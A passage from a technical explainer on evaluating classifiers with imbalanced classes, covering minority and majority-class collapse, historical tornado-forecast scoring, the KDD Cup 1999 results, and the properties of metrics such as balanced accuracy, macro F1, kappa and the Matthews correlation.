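Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight that is larger for rare classes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis repeated the digit experiment with weights inversely proportional to class size, so one image of a rare digit counted as much as ten of a common digit. The network now improved on all four digits together, and by step 70 its progress on common and rare digits was balanced.

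Their mathematical model uses milder weights, inversely proportional to the square root of class size, which make the rare-class distinction as fast to learn as the common-class one. Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the imbalance ratio, so an imbalance of 100 to 1 makes it take 10 times as long. The weights limit this to about 1.41 times as long, however severe the imbalance.

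In the model, reweighting changes how soon the network reaches its final scores but not the scores themselves. The network has enough adjustable parameters to reproduce every label exactly, which makes the error on every example zero. Zero multiplied by any weight is still zero, so the same scores minimise both the weighted and the unweighted loss.

This argument holds only if the training loss reaches zero. If a network is too small to fit every example, or if training stops early, some errors remain and the weights influence which ones. With unlimited data and a limited classifier, reweighting favours high balanced accuracy, as the equal-weight rule did in the three-class example. Experiments that Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite are consistent with this. In large networks, reweighting often did little for minority classes after very long training but helped when training stopped early.

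How much reweighting helps also depends on the classes. The reweighted network correctly classified the rare digits from the start when they were 0 and 1, which are easy to tell apart. It took longer with 2 and 3, though still less time than without weights. The mathematical analysis covers only the training examples, so it cannot show how well a reweighted network will recognise new events. Reweighting, like resampling the data, distorts the network's predicted probabilities.

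### Minority collapse

A network may never learn to tell the rare classes apart, which was the last distinction to appear in the digit experiment. Fang, He and colleagues named this outcome minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). The network's final layer holds one vector of weights for each class and computes the class's score by comparing that vector with the features of the input. In minority collapse, the vectors of all the minority classes become identical, so the network gives those classes equal probabilities for every input.

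Fang and colleagues predicted this from a simplified model of the final layer and then tested it on real networks. In one experiment they trained VGG13, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Seven classes kept all 5,000 training images, while the other three had 5,000/R each. The researchers trained for 350 epochs at various values of R and measured the angles between the three minority vectors.

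The angles shrank as R increased and reached zero at a finite ratio, close to the model's prediction. The threshold can be very high. In another network, ResNet18, the minority vectors merged at R = 5,000 with the same split of classes, which left one training image in each minority class. The proof covers only the limit as R goes to infinity, so the evidence for a finite threshold comes from numerical solutions and experiments.

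The minority classes merge because the size of the weights is limited. Most training includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. When majority examples dominate the loss, the network reduces the loss most by using weights of limited size to separate the majority classes. With stronger weight decay, the minority classes merged at a lower imbalance ratio.

The later model of Zhao and Thrampoulidis has no such penalty. Its rare classes stay merged for a long time, but the network always separates them eventually. The two results are compatible because only the earlier model limits the weights during training.

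In minority collapse, unlike majority-class collapse, a four-class detector might still identify a case as an event but be unable to distinguish types A, B and C. Minority collapse requires at least two minority classes, so it cannot occur in a detector that only separates events from non-events.

Fang and colleagues trained ResNet18 on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with seven majority classes that each had 1,000 times as many training images as each of the three minority classes. The network correctly labelled only 5.5% of test images from the minority classes. A network that recognised that these images belonged to one of the three classes, and then guessed between them, would get about 33%. ResNet18 did worse because it gave many of the images majority labels.

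Repeating minority examples during training raised minority accuracy by very different amounts. With five majority classes and VGG11, a smaller version of VGG13, accuracy rose from 20.3% to 57.2%. In the ResNet18 case above, it rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%. Repeating each minority example 1,000 times, enough to make the classes equal in size, never gave the best test result.

### Collapse in reinforcement learning

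Language models that classify text can also collapse to the majority answer, even when they write out their reasoning first. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters to classify long documents. They first taught it to imitate a larger model's reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers.

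The model wrote eight answers for each document. A correct label earned a reward of +1 and a wrong one −1, and training raised the probability of answers that scored above their group's average. The average reward is one less than twice the accuracy, so the label with the highest expected reward is the one the Bayes rule chooses. If a patient has a 30% chance of returning to hospital, predicting "not readmitted" earns an average reward of 0.4, and predicting "readmitted" earns −0.4.

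Zhou and colleagues normally filled each training batch with equal numbers of documents from each class. To see what this contributed, they also trained a version without it. They measured performance by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes:

| | Hospital readmissions | Legal contracts | Reviews of research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the smallest class | 22% | 11% | 37% |
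| Before reinforcement learning | 0.620 | 0.817 | 0.821 |
| After, with balanced batches | 0.652 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| After, without balanced batches | 0.586 | 0.857 | 0.823 |

On the readmission data, reinforcement learning without balanced batches made the model worse. The model partially collapsed, predicting readmission for only 6% of patients although 22% were readmitted. Even if all those predictions were correct, its sensitivity would be 27%.

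The evidence is limited to one of three data sets, and each result comes from a single training run. Rarity alone cannot explain the difference, because the smallest class in the contract data was half as common and the model did slightly better there without balancing. Readmission was much harder to predict from the text, as the scores before reinforcement learning show. That fits the earlier finding that imbalance does most harm when classes overlap.

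### Choosing a model by its accuracy

Developers often save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one that performs best on a validation set, which is a set of cases reserved for such choices. They choose hyperparameters, settings such as the size of each training step, in a similar way. If they judge performance by accuracy, a checkpoint that has collapsed to the majority answer can be hard to beat.

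An invented training run of the four-class detector shows how. The validation set holds 9,500 benign cases and 500 events:

| Epoch | False alarms on benign cases | Events given the correct type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 90 | 60 | 94.7% |
| 20 | 150 | 140 | 94.9% |
| 40 | 120 | 300 | 96.8% |

When the detector starts to recognise events, it raises more false alarms than it finds events, so its accuracy dips at first. Many developers stop training when the validation score has not improved for a set number of epochs. With a limit of ten, this run would end at epoch 12 and the developers would keep the checkpoint from epoch 2, which finds no events. If training had continued to epoch 40, the detector would have had higher accuracy and sensitivity than that checkpoint.

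Letting the run finish solves the problem only if accuracy eventually rises above that of the always-majority baseline, which may not happen when the classes overlap heavily. If Detector 2, with an accuracy of 92.85%, were the final checkpoint of a run, selecting the checkpoint with the highest accuracy would mean choosing an early one that labelled everything benign.

Hyperparameter searches are at particular risk because developers often compare many settings in short runs. Francazi and colleagues warn that imbalance delays learning so much that only very long runs reveal the differences between settings. In a short run, every setting may still be in the majority stage, and the most accurate one may be the one that raises the fewest false alarms. Developers can therefore reject a setting that would have found more events with longer training.

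These training curves show how selection by accuracy could go wrong, but the researchers who recorded them did not compare selection rules. Zhou and colleagues offer some related evidence from a search over prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. They used two existing methods, GEPA and MIPROv2, which scored each prompt by whether the model's labels were correct, in effect by accuracy. On the readmission data, GEPA's prompt had a balanced accuracy of 49.9%, about what a model would get by giving every patient the same label. A basic prompt with no search reached 52.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to the scoring. But MIPROv2 used the same kind of score and reached 56.8%, so selection by accuracy does not always lead to a worse model.

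A better selection score helps only if the training run produces a useful checkpoint. Zhou and colleagues chose their checkpoints by macro-F1 on validation data, and the version trained without balanced batches still missed at least 73% of readmissions.

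## What sensitivity by class reveals

Sensitivity exposes majority-class collapse because it is calculated for each class from that class's cases alone. Suppose the test set had 95,000 benign cases instead of 9,500, and Detector 1 mislabelled the same proportion of them. Its error rate would fall from 4.80% to 0.60%, although it would still mislabel 470 of the 500 events. Its sensitivities for types A, B and C would stay at 10%, 0% and 0%.

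This holds only while the cases within each class stay the same. If a class gains new kinds of cases that are harder to recognise, its sensitivity will fall, as happened in a 1999 intrusion-detection contest.

### How to read a confusion matrix

If the true classes are in the rows, a reader can check for collapse in four steps:

1. Compare the error rate with that of the always-majority baseline, which is one minus the largest row total divided by the number of cases.
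2. Divide each diagonal cell by its row total to get the sensitivity of each class.
3. In every row with low sensitivity, find the column where most of the misses land.
4. Add up the columns and look for labels that the classifier never uses, or uses far less often than the class occurs.

Detector 1 shows signs of collapse at every step. Its error rate is barely below the baseline's, its sensitivity is low for every type of event, all 470 misses are in the benign column, and the columns for B and C add up to zero.

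Detector 2 has a higher error rate than the baseline, so a reader who compared only error rates would reject it. The rows show that it labels 385 of the 500 events with the correct type, 37 with the wrong type, and 78 as benign. If any event label prompts someone to look, the 37 also count as detected, which brings the total to 422, or 84%.

The class that missed cases are assigned to can also suggest why they were missed. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains an image classifier on 90 pictures of trucks and 400 of every other class. The classifier misses most trucks and labels them mainly as automobiles, the class that looks most like them. As a result, automobiles have unusually high sensitivity but only middling precision. *DIALER* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a video labelling system that had 88.8% accuracy but recognised only 53.8% of trucks. Most of the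 system's errors on rare classes were confusions within a few pairs of similar classes, so the paper proposes extra computation only for predictions likely to involve those pairs.

Low sensitivity can have very different consequences, depending on how the model labels the cases it misses. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on 7,948 images. Its accuracy was 79.4%, while always answering "no disease" would have scored 70.3%. Its sensitivity for mild disease was zero, and it labelled 497 of the 587 mild cases as healthy. Its sensitivity for the most severe grade was 28%, but it labelled 220 of those 455 cases as moderate disease and only 107 as healthy. Most of these cases would still have been flagged, though many with too low a grade.

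### The tornado forecasts of 1884

The case against judging rare-event forecasts by accuracy dates from the nineteenth century. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began an experimental programme of tornado forecasts in March 1884. Twice a day, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes. A forecast of a tornado counted as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared in the district during the forecast period. By the end of May there were 2,803 forecasts:

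| What happened | Tornado forecast | No tornado forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 23 | 51 |
| No tornado | 72 | 2,680 | 2,752 |

Finley reported that 96.6% of all his forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. That rule would have missed all 51 tornadoes.

The 96.6% accuracy makes Finley's forecasts look almost perfect, while the comparison with the baseline makes them look worthless. Both impressions are misleading, and the rows give a fairer picture. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55%, and gave a false alarm on only 2.6% of the occasions without one. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that he predicted tornadoes about twice as often as they occurred, so his forecasts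 had not collapsed into the majority class, but 72% of those predictions were false alarms.

Finley's results for the separate periods show how poorly accuracy tracks success at finding tornadoes:

| Forecasts | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no tornado" | Tornadoes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8 hours | 94.3% | 98.3% | 6 of 13 |
| April, 8 hours | 98.2% | 98.5% | 11 of 14 |
| May, 8 hours | 98.6% | 97.5% | 8 of 14 |
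| May, 16 hours | 95.2% | 98.1% | 3 of 10 |

The 8-hour forecasts for May had the highest accuracy and were the only ones to beat the baseline. But Finley caught more tornadoes in April, when accuracy was slightly lower because there were more false alarms. (With only 10 to 14 tornadoes in each row, these differences could be due to chance.)

Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to assume that forecasting a tornado and forecasting none were equally difficult. Within six months of Finley's paper, Gilbert and two other critics had proposed measures that gave little or no credit for the 2,680 easy forecasts:

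| Proposal | Calculation | Finley's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's ratio of verification | 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) | 0.228 |
| Gilbert's ratio of success | (28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) | 0.216 |
| Peirce's measure | 28/51 − 72/2,752 | 0.523 |
| Doolittle's measure | (28/51 − 72/2,752) × (28/100 − 23/2,703) | 0.142 |

Gilbert's first ratio divides the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado occurred or was forecast. The second subtracts the 1.8 hits expected from 100 tornado forecasts made at random. The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined that Finley's results came from a mix of two forecasters, one infallible and one random, and calculated the fraction of predictions the infallible one must have made. That fraction equals the sensitivity for tornadoes minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions that had a false alarm. Several skill scores that forecasters use today are based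 on these proposals.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle combined sensitivity and precision, removing from each the part due to chance. In a later paper, Doolittle located Finley's mistake in "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions". Accuracy is such an average, with the precision for each class weighted by the number of forecasts of that class. Finley's tornado forecasts were right 28% of the time and the other forecasts, which were 27 times as numerous, were right 99.1% of the time.

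Doolittle also doubted that any single number could suit a problem with three or more kinds of event. In 1889 H. H. Clayton instead published the whole table for 154 forecasts of six kinds of weather at an observatory in Massachusetts. The forecasts were right 69% of the time, and always predicting fair weather would have been right 67% of the time. Clayton put the forecasts in the rows and the observed weather in the columns, so each column gives the sensitivity for one kind of weather. The forecasters predicted 13 of the 17 spells of rain but only 2 of the 10 spells of snow, and they had forecast fair weather for five of the others. They never predicted heavy rain, which occurred once. Clayton recommended the table because it showed at a glance where the predictions failed and could be improved.

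All these measures depend on correct records of what happened. Finley warned that the 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some recorded false alarms may have been hits, and some of the 2,680 forecasts counted as correct may have been misses.

### The KDD Cup 1999

The intrusion-detection contest whose results appeared earlier, the KDD Cup 1999, shows that a classifier can beat the always-majority baseline easily and still miss nearly all of a rare class. The largest class in the test data was denial-of-service attacks, at 73.9%, so the baseline's error rate was 26.1%. The winner's was 7.3%, and that of the simpler nearest-neighbour entry was 7.7%. The matrices that Elkan published give these sensitivities:

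| True class | Share of test data | Sensitivity, winner | Sensitivity, nearest neighbour | Winner's misses labelled "normal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% | – |
| Probe | 1.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 511 of 695 |
| Denial of service | 73.9% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 5,299 of 6,627 |
| User-to-root | 0.07% | 13.2% | 3.5% | 168 of 198 |
| Remote-to-local | 5.2% | 8.4% | 0.6% | 14,527 of 14,829 |

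(A probe is a scan for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit later.)

The winner labelled most of the misses "normal", although denial of service was almost four times as common as normal traffic. For a security team this is the worst mistake, because nobody investigates a connection labelled normal. About a quarter of the connections that the winner labelled normal were attacks.

Duplicate records may partly explain this. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) reports that the training data is 75.6% normal and only 23% denial of service, apparently after removing duplicates. Extra copies of a training example do not change which example is nearest, so normal connections may in effect have been the largest class for the nearest-neighbour entry.

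New kinds of attack were a larger cause. Two contestants, Agarwal and Joshi (2000), found in *PNrule* that 18,729 test connections, about 6%, belonged to 17 attack types that were absent from the training data. The winner recognised none of the 10,196 remote-to-local attacks of these new types, which explains much of its failure. But it recognised only 1,360 (22.7%) of the other 5,993 remote-to-local attacks, whose types were in the training data.

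Other researchers had similar trouble with these classes. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) cites a study in which Sabhnani and Serpen concluded that no classifier trained on the contest's training data could acceptably detect the two rarest classes in its test data. NSL-KDD, the later version with duplicates removed, did not solve the problem. *A Robust Comparison of the KDDCup99 and NSL-KDD IoT Network Intrusion Detection* (2019) reports that a neural network trained on NSL-KDD recognised 0.73% of remote-to-local attacks and no user-to-root attacks, and labelled most of these attacks normal.

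A suspicious cell in the matrix can also mean that the labels are wrong. In Agarwal and Joshi's first results, sensitivity on normal connections was 26.8%, and about 163,000 connections labelled normal had been classified as denial-of-service attacks. Their rule for the specific attack involved had almost never flagged a normal connection in the training data. They compared the disputed connections with known attacks and showed that the test labels were wrong, and the organisers corrected them. The accuracy of the same predictions rose from 39.75% to 92.15%.

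### Costs and changing class shares in the contest

The organisers did not rank the entries by error rate. They used a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each kind of wrong label:

| True class | Predicted normal | Predicted probe | Predicted denial of service | Predicted user-to-root | Predicted remote-to-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probe | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
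| Denial of service | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| User-to-root | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remote-to-local | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

An entry's score was its average penalty per connection. The penalty for labelling a remote-to-local attack normal was 4, twice the penalty for labelling a normal connection a remote-to-local attack. The winner scored 0.2331 and the nearest-neighbour entry 0.2523, and about 84% of the difference came from remote-to-local attacks. Only eight other entries beat nearest neighbour. Elkan estimated that the winner's lead over second and third place was too small to be statistically significant.

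Remote-to-local attacks mattered this much only because their share rose from 0.23% of the training sample to 5.20% of the test data. The task description included a warning that the two would differ. These attacks accounted for 81% of the winner's total cost, or 0.189 of its average cost of 0.2331. At their training share, with the same sensitivity, they would have added only about 0.008. A contestant who judged a model by its average cost on the training sample would have had little reason to work on detecting them.

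Elkan also compared the entries with a rule that gives every connection the same label. Labelling every test connection "denial of service", the majority class, would have had an average cost of 0.5220, well below the worst entry's 0.9414. That rule would have been right for 73.9% of the connections, with a cost of 2 for each of the others, and would have treated all 60,593 normal connections as attacks. Elkan reports 0.5220 as the average cost of labelling everything "probe", but the published costs and class counts give 1.04 for that rule, which is worse than every entry. A "probe" label has a cost of 1 for connections in the two largest classes and never more than 2 for any connection.

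### Trees and heartbeats

The contest data have unusual flaws, but the gap between common and rare classes appears in many other data sets. In *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, Weiss and Provost (2003) trained decision trees on 26 data sets, which they reduced to two classes where necessary. The minority class made up between 3.9% and 49.9% of the cases. In all 26, the trees mislabelled a larger share of minority cases than of majority cases. On average, they mislabelled 41.4% of minority cases and 10.1% of majority cases, so sensitivity was 58.6% for the minority class and 89.9% for the majority class.

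One data set required recognising the letter A among images of letters. As made up 3.9% of the cases but 58.3% of the errors. The tree's overall error rate was about 2.8%, yet it missed 41.5% of the As. On a data set about abalone, a shellfish, the tree missed 84.4% of minority cases. Its overall error rate there was about 10.6%, higher than the baseline's 8.7%.

Besides the bias towards the majority class that comes from maximising accuracy, Weiss and Provost blame a shortage of examples, since the training data may include too few from a small class to represent every kind of case in it. The gap between the error rates on minority and majority cases does not depend on prevalence alone. On a forest-cover data set where the minority share was 14.8%, the trees mislabelled 5.7% of minority cases and 4.9% of majority cases. On another, where the share was 42.2%, they mislabelled 69.8% of minority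 cases and 4.9% of majority cases.

A recent study of heartbeats gives a full confusion matrix for four classes. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, built classifiers from very simple logic operations, for devices such as pacemakers that must use little power. They tested them on recordings from patients whose data they had not used in training. The classes were normal beats, two kinds of abnormal beat that start in different parts of the heart (supraventricular and ventricular), and fusion beats, in which a ventricular beat merges with a normal one. One of their networks produced this matrix:

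| True class | Predicted normal | Predicted supraventricular | Predicted ventricular | Predicted fusion | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 42,557 | 222 | 627 | 355 | 97.2% |
| Supraventricular | 1,317 | 691 | 32 | 3 | 33.8% |
| Ventricular | 269 | 14 | 2,913 | 12 | 90.8% |
| Fusion | 289 | 1 | 93 | 5 | 1.3% |

The network was 93.5% accurate, compared with 88.6% for labelling every beat normal, but it recognised only five of 388 fusion beats. It labelled nearly all the others normal or ventricular, the two kinds of beat that a fusion beat combines. Checking only for unused labels would not have revealed the problem, because the network labelled 375 beats as fusion, close to the true number. Of the beats it labelled as fusion, 355 were normal.

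Ranking the networks by accuracy would have favoured an even worse detector. The most accurate type of network reached 94.4%, but recognised only 4.7% of supraventricular beats and 0.5% of fusion beats. Its extra accuracy came from normal beats, of which it recognised 99.7%. Another network was 88.7% accurate but scored zero on a measure of agreement beyond chance, as it would if it labelled nearly every beat normal. Unstable training caused the zero score, and the problem disappeared when the researchers kept the network's internal values between 0 and 1.

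Mommen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may be a poor measure for these data, and attribute the failure on fusion beats to the small number of examples. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepArrhythmia*, tested a very different system, which combined a language model with specialised tools for measuring heartbeats. On the same collection of recordings, it labelled about 95% of beats correctly but recognised only 3.9% of fusion beats. Larger versions of the language model recognised supraventricular beats better but did little for fusion beats. According to *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (2025), the US standard for testing such systems specifies sensitivity, precision and the false positive rate, which take priority because the majority class can heavily bias overall accuracy.

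### Why one sensitivity is not enough

A classifier can reach 100% sensitivity for any one class by assigning every case to that class. If a detector labelled all 10,000 cases in the constructed example type C, it would find all 50 events of that type but have an error rate of 99.5%. Finley could have predicted all 51 tornadoes by forecasting one every time, but he would also have issued 2,752 false alarms.

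This can happen by accident when the class is the majority. *Leveraging machine learning algorithms to assess the impact of cervical cancer* tested three models that predict whether patients survive. It defines sensitivity as the fraction of survivors a model identifies, and describes the models' sensitivity as high. One model predicted survival for all 743 patients in the test set, so its sensitivity for survivors was 100%, but it identified none of the 134 patients who died. A second model also identified none of the deaths, and the third identified four.

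The sensitivities of all the classes, including the majority, should be read together. If a rule ignores its input, whether it always gives the same label or picks labels at random, its sensitivities add up to 100%, so it can raise one only by lowering another. Peirce's measure applies this check to two classes by adding their sensitivities and subtracting 100%. Finley's forecasts had sensitivities of 55% and 97%, which add up to 152%, well above the 100% expected from guessing.

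Even a full set of sensitivities does not show what fraction of alarms are real. Detector 2 labels 93.7% of benign cases correctly, but its 600 false alarms outnumber the 422 real events it flags.

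## What single-number scores show and hide

A four-class detector has four sensitivities and four precisions, but a developer comparing dozens of models or an organiser ranking contest entries usually wants a single number per model or entry. The common scores all come from the confusion matrix, but they differ in how much weight they give a rare class and in how they score a detector that ignores its input.

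In the formulas below, K is the number of classes and N is the number of cases. For class i, nᵢ is the number of cases that truly belong to it, uᵢ is the number the classifier assigns to it, and cᵢ is the number correctly assigned to it. The letter a stands for accuracy and e for the accuracy expected by chance.

| Score | Formula | Always benign | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | a = Σ cᵢ / N | 0.950 | 0.952 | 0.929 |
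| Balanced accuracy | (1/K) Σ cᵢ/nᵢ | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.793 |
| Geometric mean of sensitivities | (Π cᵢ/nᵢ)^(1/K) | 0 | 0 | 0.788 |
| Macro F1 | (1/K) Σ F1ᵢ | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.587 |
| Prevalence-weighted F1 | Σ (nᵢ/N) F1ᵢ | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.941 |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − e) / (1 − e) | 0 | 0.106 | 0.506 |
| Multiclass Matthews correlation | (a − e) / √[(1 − Σ(uᵢ/N)²)(1 − Σ(nᵢ/N)²)] | 0 | 0.205 | 0.543 |

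F1ᵢ is the harmonic mean of the precision and sensitivity of class i, which simplifies to 2cᵢ/(nᵢ + uᵢ). A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so F1ᵢ is high only when both are high. For Detector 1, the simplified formula gives types B and C an F1 of zero, even though their precision is undefined. A program that instead dropped these two classes from the average would give Detector 1 a macro F1 of 0.576, almost the same as Detector 2's 0.587.

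Kappa and the Matthews correlation both start from accuracy and subtract e, the accuracy a classifier would reach by using each label just as often but at random:

e = Σ (nᵢ/N)(uᵢ/N).

For Detector 1, the accuracy expected by chance, e, is 0.946, so its actual accuracy of 0.952 is only 0.006 better than chance. Detector 2 uses the benign label less often, which lowers e to 0.855 and puts its accuracy 0.073 above chance. Kappa divides the gain over chance by the largest gain possible. The Matthews correlation divides the same gain by a measure of how spread out the predicted labels and the true classes are. With two classes, it is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the predicted labels and the true classes. For the always-majority baseline, the Matthews formula gives zero divided by zero, which most users count as zero.

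Detector 2 ranks first on every score in the table except accuracy, but its lead on prevalence-weighted F1 is less than 0.01. The geometric mean gives Detector 1 the same score as a rule that ignores its input.

### Averages that turn back into accuracy

Micro-averaging adds up the counts for all classes before calculating a score. When each case has one true class and receives one label, micro-averaged precision, sensitivity and F1 all equal accuracy, so they do not correct for class imbalance. If Detector 2 labels a type A case benign, the error counts as a miss for type A and a false alarm for benign. Its 715 errors therefore produce 715 misses and 715 false alarms, and micro-averaged precision and sensitivity are both 9,285/(9,285 + 715) = 0.9285. Micro F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is also 0.9285.

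Prevalence-weighted sensitivity, or weighted recall, also equals accuracy, as the algebra at the start showed. A results table can therefore list accuracy, micro F1 and weighted recall side by side and report the same number three times. Micro F1 no longer equals accuracy if the micro-average leaves out the majority class. Over types A, B and C only, micro F1 is 0.11 for Detector 1 and 0.51 for Detector 2.

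Prevalence-weighted F1 behaves much like accuracy because 95% of the weight falls on the benign class. Opitz found no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy and proved that correcting an error can lower it, a defect accuracy doesn't have.

Macro-averaging calculates a score for each class and then takes the plain average. Balanced accuracy, which many papers call macro recall, is the macro-average of sensitivity. Opitz interprets it as the probability that the classifier correctly labels a case drawn at random from a randomly chosen class. He also relates it to the profit of a bettor who stakes one coin on each of the classifier's labels at fair odds, which pay 1.05 coins for a correct "benign" and 200 for a correct "type C". The average profit per case is the number of classes times balanced accuracy, minus one. The bettor would gain 2.17 coins per case with Detector 2 and 0.10 with Detector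 1, and would break even with the always-majority baseline.

An average can still hide a weak class. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral and the organisers ranked them by balanced accuracy. One of the two joint winners scored 68.1%, with sensitivities of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%. The fifth-placed system scored 66.9%, but its sensitivities were more even, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. A user who did not know which kind of tweet would be common might well prefer it.

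The geometric mean penalises such unevenness, but a sensitivity of zero in one class makes the whole score zero, however good the others are. A detector that recognised every benign, type A and type B case but no type C case would score 0, the same as Detector 1, although its balanced accuracy would be 0.75. When a class has very few test cases, this can happen by chance. A detector that truly recognises 40% of a class has about an 8% chance of missing every case in a sample of five.

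### Two formulas called macro F1

The macro F1 in the table is the average of the class F1 scores. Other authors average the precisions and sensitivities separately, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), an overview of multiclass scores, defines macro F1 the second way.

Macro F1 can be calculated as the average of the classes' F1 scores or as the harmonic mean of their average precision and average sensitivity. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second formula never gives a lower value than the first and can exceed it by as much as 0.5. The gap is widest when some classes have high precision and low sensitivity and others have the reverse, which is typical of a classifier biased towards one label. In one example, a classifier labels 100 cases of each of two classes correctly but assigns another 10,000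 cases of the second class to the first. Both classes have an F1 of about 0.02, so the first formula gives 0.02. Average precision and average sensitivity are both 0.505, so the second gives 0.505.

The second formula gives the two detectors scores of 0.334 and 0.614, compared with 0.288 and 0.587 under the first. The detectors rank in the same order under both formulas, but Opitz and Burst show a case where making a classifier more biased raises one score and lowers the other. They recommend the first formula because people usually choose macro F1 to give rare classes equal weight.

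Readers often cannot tell which version of macro F1 a paper uses. Opitz checked 42 papers describing recent language-processing contests, where macro F1 was the most frequent metric, and found a formula for the chosen metric in only 23.8% of them. One team later reported that it had developed its system with one version of macro F1 while the organisers scored it with the other.

### What an uninformed detector should score

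Weather forecasters have a requirement for this, which they call equitability: every forecasting system that ignores the evidence should earn the same expected score, whether it always issues the same forecast or issues forecasts at random. Applied to the 10,000-case test set, four such rules would score as follows on average:

| Score | Always benign | Random, in proportion to prevalence | Random, 25% each | Always type C |
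|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.950 | 0.904 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.038 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.002 |
| Prevalence-weighted F1 | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| Kappa and Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only balanced accuracy, kappa and the Matthews correlation pass. The others pay an uninformed detector more for some habits than for others.

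*Equitability Revisited* (Hogan, Ferro and colleagues, 2010) explains why unequal scores for random forecasters are a problem even for someone who only wants a ranking. If two random forecasters can get different scores, a forecaster with some skill may rank below the higher-scoring one, and would score better by ignoring the evidence and guessing in the proportions the metric favours. Macro F1 allows this. Suppose a detector recognises 40% of every class and spreads its errors evenly over the other labels. Its balanced accuracy is 0.40, well above the 0.25 that guessing would give, but its macro F1 is only 0.19, below the 0.24 that a detector would get on the test set by always answering "benign".

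Lev Gandin and Allan Murphy, who defined equitability in 1992, added a second requirement that the score be a weighted sum of the table's cells, with weights that depend only on how common the event is. For two classes, the only scores that meet both requirements are Peirce's 1884 measure and its linear rescalings, which include balanced accuracy. Hogan and colleagues argue that the second requirement lacks a comparable justification and can be dropped.

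They also found that the "equitable threat score", as forecasters now call Gilbert's ratio of success, is not equitable. It gives random forecasts a positive score on average, which drops below 0.01 only with more than about 30 forecasts. Two scores popular for rare events approach equitability far more slowly. With 1,000 forecasts of an event that occurs 2% of the time, they give random forecasts an average of about −0.5, and this average comes within 0.01 of zero only with more than 25,000 forecasts.

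Forecasters call kappa the Heidke skill score. *Multicategorical Skill Scores*, the Developmental Testbed Center's guide for users of weather models, notes that forecasts are often compared with an older version of the model or the long-run climate instead of with random forecasts. Similarly, a team replacing a working detector can use the old one as a more demanding reference than chance.

### What the axioms rule out

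Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021), in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, listed properties that a score should have and proved which scores have them. Their constant baseline property, which is close to equitability, requires that random labels get the same expected score however often each label appears. Monotonicity means that correcting an error must raise the score. Symmetry means that swapping the predictions and the true labels leaves the score unchanged. The distance property means that the shortfall from a perfect score behaves like a distance, so two labellings that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other.

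No score for two classes can have all of these. The proof takes n cases, of which one is positive, and compares four predictions:

- a perfect one, with score c
- one with a single positive in the wrong place, with score s₁
- one with two positives, one of them right, with score h
- one with two positives, both wrong, with score s₂

A random prediction with one positive is perfect with probability 1/n, and a random prediction with two includes the right one with probability 2/n. The constant baseline makes their expected scores equal:

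c + (n − 1)s₁ = 2h + (n − 2)s₂.

If two labellings have one positive each, in different places, and a third has both positives, then the third is at distance c − h from each of the others. The distance property therefore requires c − s₁ ≤ 2(c − h). Combining the two statements gives s₁ ≤ s₂. A prediction with an extra false alarm would then score at least as well as one without it, which violates monotonicity.

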